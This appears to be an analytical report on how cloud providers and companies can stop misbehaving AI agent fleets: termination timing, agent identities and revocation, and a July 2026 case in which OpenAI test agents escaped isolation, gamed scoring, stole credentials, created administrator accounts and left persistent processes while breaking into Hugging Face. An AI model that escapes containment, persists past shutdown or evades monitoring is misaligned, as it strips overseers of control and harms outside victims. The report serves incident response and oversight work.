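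`aws autoscaling update-auto-scaling-group --auto-scaling-group-name agents --min-size 0 --max-size 0 --desired-capacity 0`

The software then terminates the machines itself. The minimum has to be zero because AWS rejects a target below the minimum. Setting the maximum to zero also matters because work piles up once the agents stop, and a rule that adds machines in response could otherwise raise the target again. Customers can protect individual machines from this kind of reduction, and the engineer then has to remove the protection or terminate those machines directly.

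The service control policy above forbids launching machines, but it wouldn't stop autoscaling from doing so, even if an administrator applied it to the whole organisation. Autoscaling launches machines through a special role that belongs to the AWS service, and service control policies don't apply to such roles.

How quickly the fleet grows back depends on AWS's launch limits. If the July 2024 limits applied to autoscaling, the company would have more than 1,100 agents again within a minute of the mass termination.

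### How long a stop takes

The time needed to stop a fleet can be written as a sum:

stop time = detection + decision + propagation + N/k

Detection is the time from the start of the misbehaviour until someone notices it. Decision is the time people take to agree to stop the agents, and propagation is the time the order takes to reach the systems that carry it out. N is the number of agents, each on its own machine, and k is the number of machines terminated per second. The numbers below are illustrative.

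| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes |
| Decision | 10 minutes |
| Propagation | 30 seconds |
| Terminating 5,000 machines at 100 a second | 50 seconds |
| Total | 41 minutes 20 seconds |

The terminations take only 2% of the total time. Doubling the termination rate would save the company 25 seconds, while noticing the problem in half the time would save 15 minutes. An agent that completes a step every 10 seconds, as in the earlier example, would complete 243 steps before the first termination, and the whole fleet would complete about 1.2 million.

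A rate of 100 a second may also be too optimistic for EC2. Under the July 2024 limits, an account that had used up its saved permits could terminate 20 machines a second, so 5,000 would take 4 minutes 10 seconds. The slower rate makes little difference when people take 40 minutes to notice the problem and decide what to do. But if software detects the problem in one minute and needs nobody's approval, the stop would take 2 minutes 20 seconds at 100 machines a second and 5 minutes 40 seconds at 20.

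Detection can't be faster than the records it relies on. A program that watches flow logs with the default settings may wait ten minutes for the aggregation window to close and then longer for the log to arrive. A budget alarm could take most of a day. Gateway rules avoid this delay by checking each tool call before it happens, but they only catch actions that someone thought to forbid.

A company can decide faster to stop a fleet if it prepares in advance. Cloudaware's *REL05-BP07 Implement emergency levers*, a copy of AWS's reliability guidance, recommends that customers prepare quick, tested ways to disable or throttle parts of their systems. AWS wrote this guidance to keep services available during a surge in demand, but the same preparation would work for agents. A company could test a script that sets every group to zero and adopt a rule that lets the night-shift engineer run it without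 a director's approval.

### Spot machines and the October 2025 outage

AWS already forcibly terminates customers' machines at large scale as a routine operation. It sells spare capacity at a steep discount as spot machines, on the condition that it can take them back when it needs them, normally with two minutes' warning. Customers therefore write software that saves its progress and resumes on another machine. An agent fleet designed this way would recover from a safety stop as easily as from an ordinary interruption if the stop ended its machines but not the software that restarts them.

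However, termination depends on the control plane, and part of it failed in northern Virginia on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the program that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many of AWS's own services depend on. One copy of the program wrote an outdated set of addresses, and a second copy running at the same time then deleted that set because it was old, which left the database with no address.

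The machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, but AWS became less able to control them. A management program checks each physical server every few minutes and holds what AWS calls a lease on it, which allows AWS to keep track of changes such as shutdowns and reboots. The checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed, and the leases gradually expired over two and a half hours. A server whose lease had expired needed a new one before its virtual machines could change state again.

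If an operator had tried to terminate 5,000 agents that night, the order would probably have failed on a growing share of them. The loss of control was partial, since AWS mentions machines that it or its customers terminated during the event. But the loss of control outlasted the original fault. When the database came back at 2:25 in the morning, so many servers needed new leases at once that attempts expired before the management program could complete them. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this. They restricted incoming requests, restarted parts of the system and had all the leases back by 5:28, five hours and 40 minutes after the trouble began. Launches didn't fully return to normal until the afternoon.

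The operator would have had trouble even giving the order. Many customers couldn't sign in to AWS's web console until 1:25, and customers couldn't open a support case until 2:40. AWS took 50 minutes to identify the source of the outage. Akamai, which competes with AWS, notes that companies' written emergency procedures depended on AWS interfaces that were no longer available.

Launches failed too, so the fleet couldn't have grown during the outage. The company would have been left with roughly the agents it had when the outage began, and little control over them. AWS deliberately designs its services to keep running when the system that controls them fails. Most customers want this. A hospital, for example, doesn't want its records system to go down because AWS can't start new machines. In a fail-closed system, by contrast, activity stops when the controlling system fails.

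Customers can make their agents fail closed by giving them permissions that expire. Tsipursky suggests credentials that last only for a planned maintenance window, with the same limits on any delegated task. An agent with one-hour credentials would lose access within the hour unless something renewed them, even if nobody could reach its machine. During the outage, the AWS service that issues temporary credentials had errors for about an hour and a half, so some software may have lost access this way. The drawback is that a fleet doing useful work would stop too.

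On the same night, some of AWS's automated health checks alternated between passing and failing healthy machines, and repeatedly took them out of service. Engineers eventually switched off part of the automation to bring the machines back. A program that stops agents without human approval could similarly shut down an entire fleet by mistake.

### Garman's case for putting the emergency stop last

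On 23 November 2026, Garman, the AWS chief executive, published a blog post arguing that companies should rely on engineering for AI safety and use an emergency stop only as a last resort. *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI* (Bensinger, 2026) quotes the post at length. Garman compares AI systems to cars, whose drivers depend on the main brakes, steering and suspension and keep the emergency brake for when those fail.

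TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026) reports his warning that models change so often that their behaviour today is a poor guide to their behaviour in a few months. He calls them optimisers that push towards whatever objective they have and go through any gap in their boundaries. He concludes that companies should control outcomes "regardless of what's running inside" a system. He says an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer, and that developers should stress-test these limits and monitor their models continuously.

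If the refund agent with the $500 limit started paying out $499 every ten seconds, it would give away about $124,000 before someone stopped it after 41 minutes, as in the stop-time example. Brooker also describes a stricter rule, under which a refund cannot exceed the purchase price and each order can have only one. The loss then cannot exceed what customers paid, however slowly anyone reacts. For harm that takes a single step, such as publishing a stolen database, even a two-minute stop comes too late, and only a limit already in place can help.

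Attackers are also getting faster. ITPro reports that Garman claimed at re:Invent that the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it has fallen from months to minutes. If he is right, most of the damage will be done before staff can meet to decide how to respond.

But recent failures happened because the limits didn't hold. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, cites Anthropic's disclosure that several of its models reached real systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. The piece argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented this, and that the companies needed to know which credentials and network paths their agents could reach. That is true of prevention, but a stop can still limit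 the damage once an incident has begun. The same piece mentions more than 2,000 malicious packages that appeared on the software registry RubyGems in May 2026, which researchers attributed to a swarm of OpenAI agents. Stopping the swarm after the first hundred packages would have prevented most of the uploads.

Narrow permissions can also stop the bug-fixing agents from doing their job, which requires running unfamiliar code and downloading software. The company can forbid them to touch its payroll, but it can't forbid everything an attacker might do with a working computer and a network connection. Monitoring, the other part of Garman's case, is only useful if somebody can act on what it finds, which usually means stopping a fleet in some way if it is already misbehaving. The controls described above are closer to ordinary brakes than his analogy suggests, since an engineer might use them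 to end a suspicious session every week.

TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called in a September 2025 speech for stop switches built into the hardware of AI clusters. He argued that today's safety software assumes operators can always shut the system down, and he wanted the hardware to guarantee that they can. Ho and Garman agree that the controls should not depend on the model's good behaviour. Ho is more worried that the model might interfere with the stop itself, which would matter most for an agent that had obtained administrator credentials. Amazon has also accepted the idea of a last resort. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other companies in voluntary commitments that CNET's *AI 'Kill Switch' Promised by Tech Heavyweights* describes as a promise to build a kill switch. The companies made a narrower promise, which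 was not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold.

Garman also has a product to sell. His post appeared a week before re:Invent, where AWS launched a set of agent controls called "Trust in Depth". *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift* (Furrier, 2026) reports that one of them, AWS Greenlight, uses mathematical proof to check specific rules for what agents may do. Garman told Furrier that AWS thinks of agents as its customers. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* notes that AWS takes in roughly $150 billion a year and is Anthropic's main partner for training models. AWS earns money when agents run and when customers buy tools to restrain them, but less when someone shuts a fleet down.

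This interest may help explain why his argument is mostly about customers who want to control their own agents. Such a customer can narrow permissions, buy Greenlight and turn on every log. A customer who starts 5,000 agents to break into other companies will do none of these things, and the companies under attack can't do them for the customer. They can block the traffic and report it to AWS, but the agents keep running until AWS acts. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says the company's Trust & Safety and Fraud teams can block or evict the customer.

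## Stopping agents through their identities: Microsoft, Amazon and Google

When AWS evicts a customer, it stops everything in the account. If only one of the software company's 5,000 bug-fixing agents is misbehaving, the company would rather withdraw that agent's permissions and leave the others working. To do that, it has to give each agent its own identity. Companies have often let many programs share an identity, so an administrator can't cut off one program without cutting off the rest.

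All three large cloud providers now offer separate identities for agents. Microsoft has made its system, Entra Agent ID, generally available, while Amazon's was still in preview in December 2026.

### How an agent gets a Microsoft identity

Entra is Microsoft's service for signing employees in to its email and shared files, and to many other companies' software. Each customer has its own section of Entra, called a tenant. To add agents to the tenant, a developer creates a blueprint, which is a template for one type of agent, and then uses it to create an agent identity for each agent. Microsoft says that Agent 365, its product for managing agents, includes a tool that creates the blueprint and the identities and sets their permissions with a single command.

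In Microsoft's example, a company deploys a sales assistant five times, for teams covering different regions and customer sizes. The five agents have separate identities but share a blueprint, so an administrator can disable one agent or all of them, or withdraw a single permission from the whole group. A blueprint can have many more identities, up to a quota.

When an agent needs to open a file, its software asks Entra for an access token, a signed digital pass that identifies its holder and shows when it expires. The software then presents the token to the service that stores the file. Microsoft explains that the credentials for requesting tokens belong to the blueprint, so every agent created from it uses the same credentials.

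### Disabling one agent, or all of them

An administrator can disable an agent identity from Entra's admin page. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that the agent can then no longer get tokens or sign in, but that Entra keeps its record. Disabling the blueprint does the same to every agent created from it. Rencore's *Automations for Microsoft Agent 365*, the documentation for a third-party management tool, calls this a "kill switch". It works by changing a single setting in Entra from true to false.

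Disabling an identity doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens an agent already holds. Entra's access tokens normally last 60 to 90 minutes. Some Microsoft services can reject a disabled account's token early, but a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires. An agent that completes a step every 10 seconds could take 360 more steps in an hour.

Entra can also block every agent in a tenant through Conditional Access, its system of rules for who may sign in. Microsoft provides three ready-made rules because agents can get access in three ways: under their own identities, through user accounts created for them, or on behalf of a signed-in employee. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, notes that a rule for agent identities doesn't apply when an agent acts on behalf of an employee, because Entra checks the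 employee instead. An administrator who turned on only that rule might believe every agent was blocked while some still had access through employees.

Microsoft advises customers to run these rules in a report-only mode first, to see what they would block. A company should do this well before an emergency, because a trial run during one would delay stopping the agents. It should also find out how its Microsoft products behave when agent identities stop working. Microsoft warns that some may fail and others may fall back to ordinary software accounts, which lack the tracking and controls designed for agents. A tenant-wide block could therefore leave some agents running and make them harder to find.

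### Who may disable an agent

The customer's administrators can disable any agent in their tenant. Each agent can also have a sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose and doesn't have to be technical. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can re-enable it. This suits an emergency because a sponsor who notices a problem can stop the agent immediately, and someone else has to agree before it restarts.

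A software vendor may use one blueprint for an agent that it sells to many companies. If the vendor disables the blueprint in all tenants, the agent can stop working for every customer. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should have the authority to stop an agent built into business software, and Entra gives that authority to both.

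Microsoft can also disable agent identities. Rencore's inventory of these identities includes a field that shows whether Microsoft has disabled one. This is the closest equivalent in Entra to AWS evicting a customer, but it can be much more precise, because Microsoft can disable one agent and leave the customer's email running.

Microsoft is also previewing a policy for forgotten agents. It notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. This reduces the number of unused accounts an attacker could take over, but it won't stop a runaway agent, because a runaway agent is still active.

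### One misbehaving sub-agent out of ten

Suppose a lead agent starts ten sub-agents to work on different parts of a bug, and the seventh begins copying customer records. The company has given each of the eleven agents its own identity from one blueprint. Microsoft describes agent identities as children of the blueprint's account in the tenant, so the lead agent and its sub-agents are siblings in Entra, even though the lead agent started the others.

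| What the administrator disables | Sub-agent 7 | Lead agent | Other nine sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 7's identity | Gets no new tokens | Keeps its access | Keep their access |
| The lead agent's identity | Keeps its access | Gets no new tokens | Keep their access, but may run out of instructions |
| The blueprint | Gets no new tokens | Gets no new tokens | Get no new tokens |

Disabling the lead agent is the wrong response, because the sub-agent can keep copying records. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the stop would carry over to sub-agents, but in Entra it doesn't, because Entra's hierarchy doesn't record which agent started which. Disabling the blueprint does stop the copying once the existing tokens expire, but it also cuts off every other agent the company has created from that blueprint. If the company used one blueprint for its whole fleet, all 5,000 agents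 would be cut off.

Disabling only sub-agent 7 is the most precise choice, but the lead agent may treat the loss as a fault and start a replacement. The replacement could repeat the behaviour if the lead agent's instructions caused it. If the lead agent has permission to create identities, it could also give the replacement a new one. The administrator should therefore withdraw that permission or pause the lead agent's work before disabling sub-agent 7.

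The other weakness is the shared blueprint credential. If sub-agent 7 can read that credential, it could request a token in the name of any of the other ten agents. Microsoft offers a separate program, called a sidecar, that fetches tokens for agents, and a developer can use it to keep the credential away from the code the agents run. Without that separation, disabling one identity may not stop an agent that is trying to get around the block.

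All of this assumes that the developer gave the sub-agents separate identities. If all eleven share the lead agent's identity, Entra can't tell them apart, and the administrator can only stop all of them or none.

### Amazon's and Google's systems

Agents on Amazon's cloud, AWS, can also share an identity, because programs there get their permissions from a role and a company may run hundreds of agents under one. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that Amazon's new agent identities, now in preview, let customers tell apart agents with the same role, both in logs and in access rules. AWS checks the hosting service's data on a running agent against a template, then issues credentials that follow SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software.

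AWS issues two types of credential. One is a signed token that lasts up to an hour. The other is a certificate that lasts 12 hours by default, which an administrator can shorten to one hour, according to 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*. These lifetimes matter most when an agent uses services outside AWS. Inside AWS, an administrator can write a rule denying access to one agent. AWS checks its rules on every request, so the rule should work even if the agent's credentials haven't expired. An outside service that accepts the certificate doesn't check these rules, so a stolen certificate could work there for up to 12 hours.

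AWS's *Controlling access with IAM policies* explains that an organisation can also restrict, across all its accounts, who may request tokens for outside services. This stops agents from renewing their access but, as with Entra, does not revoke the tokens they already hold.

Google Cloud's equivalent also follows SPIFFE and gives each agent on its agent-hosting service a separate identity. Google ties each agent's access tokens to a certificate on the machine where the agent runs, so a token copied to another machine should fail. An administrator stops an agent by removing its permissions, which usually takes effect within minutes.

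| System | What has an identity | What an administrator can withdraw | How soon access ends | Agents hosted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Each registered agent and each blueprint | One agent's access, a blueprint's, or that of every agent in the tenant | Up to 60 to 90 minutes for tokens already issued | Yes, if a developer connects them |
| AWS IAM for Agents (preview) | Each agent and sub-agent | One agent's permissions, or a whole role's | Almost at once inside AWS; up to 1 hour for tokens and 12 hours for certificates elsewhere | No; it covers AgentCore and Amazon's managed Kubernetes service |
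| Google Cloud agent identity | Each agent on supported Google services | One agent's permissions | Usually minutes | No |

Giving agents separate identities doesn't narrow their permissions. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that an agent running under a broad role can still do everything the role allows. If the software company gives its 5,000 agents new identities but keeps their old role, any of them could still delete a database, although the company will know which one did it.

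Agents often work across several companies' services, and each provider can withdraw only the access it controls. Microsoft documents how to connect Amazon Bedrock agents to Entra, and its *Amazon Web Services Federation* describes how a program on AWS can exchange its AWS identity for an Entra token. Disabling such an agent in Entra cuts it off from the company's files at Microsoft but leaves its AWS permissions in place, so an administrator has to stop it in both systems.

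Amazon is trying to control some of this outside access itself. In November 2026 it previewed AWS IAM Credential Broker, a service that stores a customer's credentials for Salesforce, Azure, Google Cloud and other systems, and gives agents only short-lived tokens. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* reports that a user approves the access once, after which the service renews the tokens in the background. An administrator can therefore cut off many connections from one place, but an agent can also keep its access long after the person who approved it has forgotten doing so.

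Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer in *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that large companies will need to govern agents across clouds and applications as one environment. She doesn't think the industry has fully solved this, and she recommends independent tests of the controls when one provider supplies both the agents' machines and the security around them.

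### What revocation leaves running

Revoking an agent's identity leaves its process running, whereas terminating its machine ends the process. After Entra stops issuing tokens to sub-agent 7, the agent's sandbox is still running and its model may still be responding. The agent can analyse customer records it has already downloaded and, if its network allows, upload them to a public website that requires no login. It can also use any password it has copied or received from another agent. OpenAI's agents shared credentials in this way in July 2026. Because the process is still running, an investigator can examine the agent's memory.

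In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike launched AI Kill Switch as part of a platform that monitors agents inside an organisation. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, CrowdStrike says the product can terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from starting again and cut off its access to the organisation's network. The product's scope is narrower than its name suggests, because CrowdStrike needs some control over a machine to terminate a process on it. It is unlikely to have that control if the agent runs at a supplier or in an attacker's cloud account. Cutting off network access protects the organisation's own systems, but an agent on an outside machine can still reach everyone else's.

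A company could sensibly use both approaches, first disabling the agent's identity, which takes effect wherever the agent runs, and then ending the process. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that a gateway can also flag a sudden rise in tool calls, an unusually large download or repeated permission denials. Any of these signs might have exposed sub-agent 7 early.

### Finding the right agent

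Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the difficult part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Entra helps to some extent. Microsoft lists six kinds of suspicious behaviour that Entra looks for in agents, such as a spike in sign-ins or attempts to use unfamiliar resources. But Entra detects all six offline, meaning after the activity has taken place.

Some of Microsoft's activity logs can also mislead an investigator, because they record an agent as an ordinary application, or as a user if it has a user account. The investigator has to match these entries with separate sign-in logs to find out that an agent was responsible.

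An agent is even harder to single out when it runs on an employee's laptop and uses the employee's own access. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows how to mark such an agent's activity in AWS's logs. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex leave a session number in the settings of every program they start, and Steele's method passes that number on to AWS. An administrator can then trace the deletion of a storage folder, for example, to a particular session. The method depends on agents identifying themselves, which Steele says they generally do. An agent could presumably avoid being traced by deleting the number first.

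Some agents have no agent identity. Microsoft's older tools registered agents as ordinary applications, so the rules for blocking agent identities don't apply to these agents. In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving agents built with one of these tools, Copilot Studio, to the new system. An agent that an employee has set up with a shared password may not appear in Entra even as an application. According to Inside IT, Amazon says its Continuum security service will look for unregistered agents, including those in Azure and Google Cloud.

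In an April 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in non-human identities, according to ITPro. These include accounts for ordinary scripts and applications as well as agents. The figure doesn't show how many companies give each agent its own account or could revoke one within an hour.

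## The July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: who saw the agents and who stopped them

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of AI agents while running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software through known flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone without open internet access, but it had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. Some of the agents left their intended environment, found one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

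*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most independent account of the incident. The investigators worked for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 of those later joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

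The investigators and OpenAI agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company investigated the incident. Most of the evidence on what its staff noticed, and when, comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

### Whose machines the agents used

OpenAI had more control over these agents than any cloud provider in the earlier examples. It had trained the models, ran the inference, and operated the container service in which the agents executed commands. Some of this infrastructure ran on a public cloud, whose owner OpenAI's report does not name. The agents also took over a container that someone else was renting from Modal, and from there they reached Hugging Face's production systems.

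The table sets out each operator's position. The entries for Modal and for OpenAI's cloud provider are inferences from how such services usually work.

| Machines | Who held the account | What the operator could see | What the operator could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's container service | OpenAI | The agents' commands and written reasoning; network traffic | Model output, containers, network access and the test itself |
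| OpenAI's clusters on a public cloud | OpenAI, as a customer | OpenAI: its machines and their use of identities. The provider: requests made with OpenAI's credentials | OpenAI: machines and credentials. The provider: the same machines, or the whole account |
| A container on Modal | A customer of Modal | The customer: what people submitted to its application. Modal: traffic and resource use | Both: the container and its network access |
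| Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, partly on public clouds | Requests, commands and the use of its credentials | Access to its own systems |

Only OpenAI could shut down the agents. Modal and Hugging Face could each cut off something the agents were using, but the models would have kept running at OpenAI and could have looked for another route, of which they had several. OpenAI (2026), in the statement that first disclosed its role, reported that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident, along with public websites for sharing text and capturing web pages.

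On 19 July, agents obtained valid credentials for OpenAI's cloud environment and used them to read stored passwords and create load balancers, which can expose internal machines to the internet. OpenAI's cloud provider would normally have a record of these requests, but they would have looked like the work of OpenAI's own administrators.

### Eight weeks of signals and stops

OpenAI's first warning came in late May, nearly eight weeks before it began shutting the tests down. All times are in UTC.

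| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | No stop; the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of OpenAI's internal network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and judged a stop unnecessary |
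| 5 July | OpenAI investigated the failure of an internal service that agents had overloaded | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of identities at OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
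| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | It removed six pods, 22 administrator accounts and access to 311 repositories, and blocked the test |
| 23 July | | Staff reported every workload using the research model's family shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI found one more checkpoint from that family | It shut the checkpoint down |

The alert of 27 June shows that failure to act was a problem as well as detection. OpenAI's responders had already worked out that agents were passing messages through an internal service and using it to reach other parts of the network. They had the authority and the means to stop the run, and stopping it would have meant losing one test. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff advised against this. They may have seen no need to act because a hacking test sets off security alarms even when it goes to plan.

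On 5 July OpenAI stopped a service that supplied software packages, but it didn't stop the agents. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the service, so OpenAI could only cut them all off at once. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board, which the leaders in charge didn't know existed. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and they set up a new message board the same day.

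Ending every agent instance on 5 July might not have prevented this either. OpenAI had been training the research model during the weeks when agents could use the first message board, and it found that training had rewarded some of the model's rule-breaking. New instances therefore tended to look for the same kind of opening from the start. Terminating machines doesn't change what a model learned in training, so a provider would have to stop each new fleet as it appeared.

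### The intrusion, and an unexplained stop

The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July. In less than 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access in several clusters. Hugging Face noticed because the language model it uses to sort through its security records combined several weak signals that together pointed to a break-in. The company also wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had since improved its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

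Hugging Face then closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. The last action Hugging Face recorded came at 14:14 on 13 July, after its security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was about 46 hours after the first command.

By then most of the attackers had stopped. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. All eleven agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. The investigators think an outside process probably killed the agents, because none of the agents had discussed running out of budget together, but they couldn't find out what the process was. OpenAI's report doesn't mention it. The largest single reduction in the attack may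 therefore have been an accidental result of scheduling or maintenance.

The shutdown was also incomplete. It stopped most of the agents, including their leaders, and activity on the message board fell sharply, but the remaining agents carried on for another day and a half. They collected Hugging Face credentials from servers in four cloud regions on the afternoon of 12 July and downloaded private source code just after midnight. This was some of the most serious damage, and they could still do it because the stopped agents had already posted the credentials and methods where any agent could read them.

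Hugging Face had protected itself, but it couldn't stop the agents and didn't know whose they were. When it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it said it couldn't tell which model was behind the attack. On 10 July it had rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, but nobody seems to have recognised this as a sign that OpenAI had lost control of a test.

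Controls on hosted models also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the companies serving those models automatically blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. The attacking agents faced no such blocks because OpenAI had turned off their safeguards.

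### Five and a half hours at OpenAI

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's agents were still active, and after losing access to Hugging Face, they turned to OpenAI's internal network.

The alert that finally led responders to stop the agents came at 12:03 on 19 July, and they began shutting down the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of one of the machines running their containers and created a new administrator account. A single agent taking one step every 10 seconds, as in the earlier AWS example, would have completed about 2,000 steps. OpenAI's responders first had to find out what the alert meant, and only later connected it to ExploitGym.

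OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion by coincidence on 20 July (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them during its own investigation. OpenAI's first public statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate for the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the alert came six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion.

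In the clean-up on 20 July, responders ended six pods, which are groups of containers that run together, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas, that the agents had used for messages. Any of these could have helped a later agent after the original ones had gone. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model had already found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

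Some agents also set up automatic processes to send information to the message board after the agents themselves had finished. On Hugging Face's servers, agents had installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had shut down all its models on 12 July, that program would have kept running on machines OpenAI didn't control.

Stopping the model took longer than stopping the test. Staff reported that the model family's workloads were shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and inference for the research model and models derived from it. On 28 July it publicly said it had deactivated the model. The next day it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which it had missed because the checkpoint received little traffic. A developer that runs many experimental versions can't know when a shutdown is complete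 without a reliable list of where each one is running.

### What Modal could have noticed

Modal became involved in the incident because one of its customers left an application open to anyone on the internet, without requiring a login. The application was for CyberGym, a hacking test similar to ExploitGym, and was built to compile and run code that strangers submitted. An agent took control of the application's container on 9 July, and other agents used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face until 13 July.

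Modal states that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way" and that no other customer's work was affected. OpenAI reports the same, as do Wijk and colleagues. This kind of isolation protects the host and other customers from what happens inside a container, but it does little to protect outside companies that the container attacks over the internet unless someone also restricts its outgoing traffic. Modal sells controls for this and recommends that customers require a login and allow connections only to the destinations they need. This customer had evidently not restricted the container enough.

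Modal could probably have seen some of the problem without looking inside the container. The container contacted services that a testing application has little reason to use, including temporary tunnels and sites for sharing text. It also downloaded a 731-megabyte file from Hugging Face, but that alone would not have stood out because Modal's customers often download datasets from there. The clearest sign came at 22:59 on 12 July, when agents connected the container to Hugging Face's private corporate network. One company's container joining another company's internal network was enough to warrant a phone call. But the agents began downloading source code less than two hours later, so Modal would have had to recognise the connection and act on it late on a Sunday evening.

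All of these signs were harder to interpret because the customer's application ran hacking exercises for strangers, so it received attack code on a normal day. Reading the traffic wouldn't have resolved the ambiguity either, because the agents had encrypted most of their payloads. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as saying that it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs in a sandbox the agents had used, and deciphered most of the payloads with GLM-5.2. The logs mention test submissions, so this sandbox was very likely the container on Modal. The rented machine therefore probably held detailed evidence, but someone would have needed a reason to inspect it.

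An automatic rule against connections to unusual destinations would have been more useful than identity checks or quotas, especially if Modal applied it by default to any container that runs strangers' code. Identity checks on Modal's customers would not have helped, because the agents took over a legitimate customer's account instead of opening their own. Quotas would have helped little, because the agents needed only one container on Modal and their models ran on OpenAI's chips.

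None of these accounts credits a cloud provider with detecting the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to have the agents locked out of the customer's container. If Modal or its customer then closed the container, it did so at a victim's request, after four days of misuse. Modal does not claim in its statement to have detected or stopped the agents. In its first statement, OpenAI credits Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI's responders stopped the test runs.

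### What OpenAI changed by August 2026

OpenAI made its first changes on 20 July. It required all work in its research container service to run in micro virtual machines, initially blocked all their outgoing traffic, and removed the package service that agents had used to communicate. By late August it was building two layers of network control, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster, so that the second could still contain an agent that broke through the first. It also added controls to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network limits, and began installing more sensors and decoys to catch agents that tried.

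The larger change was to monitoring. OpenAI already used AI systems to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but it had not run these monitors on the tests in this incident. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during reinforcement learning or testing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

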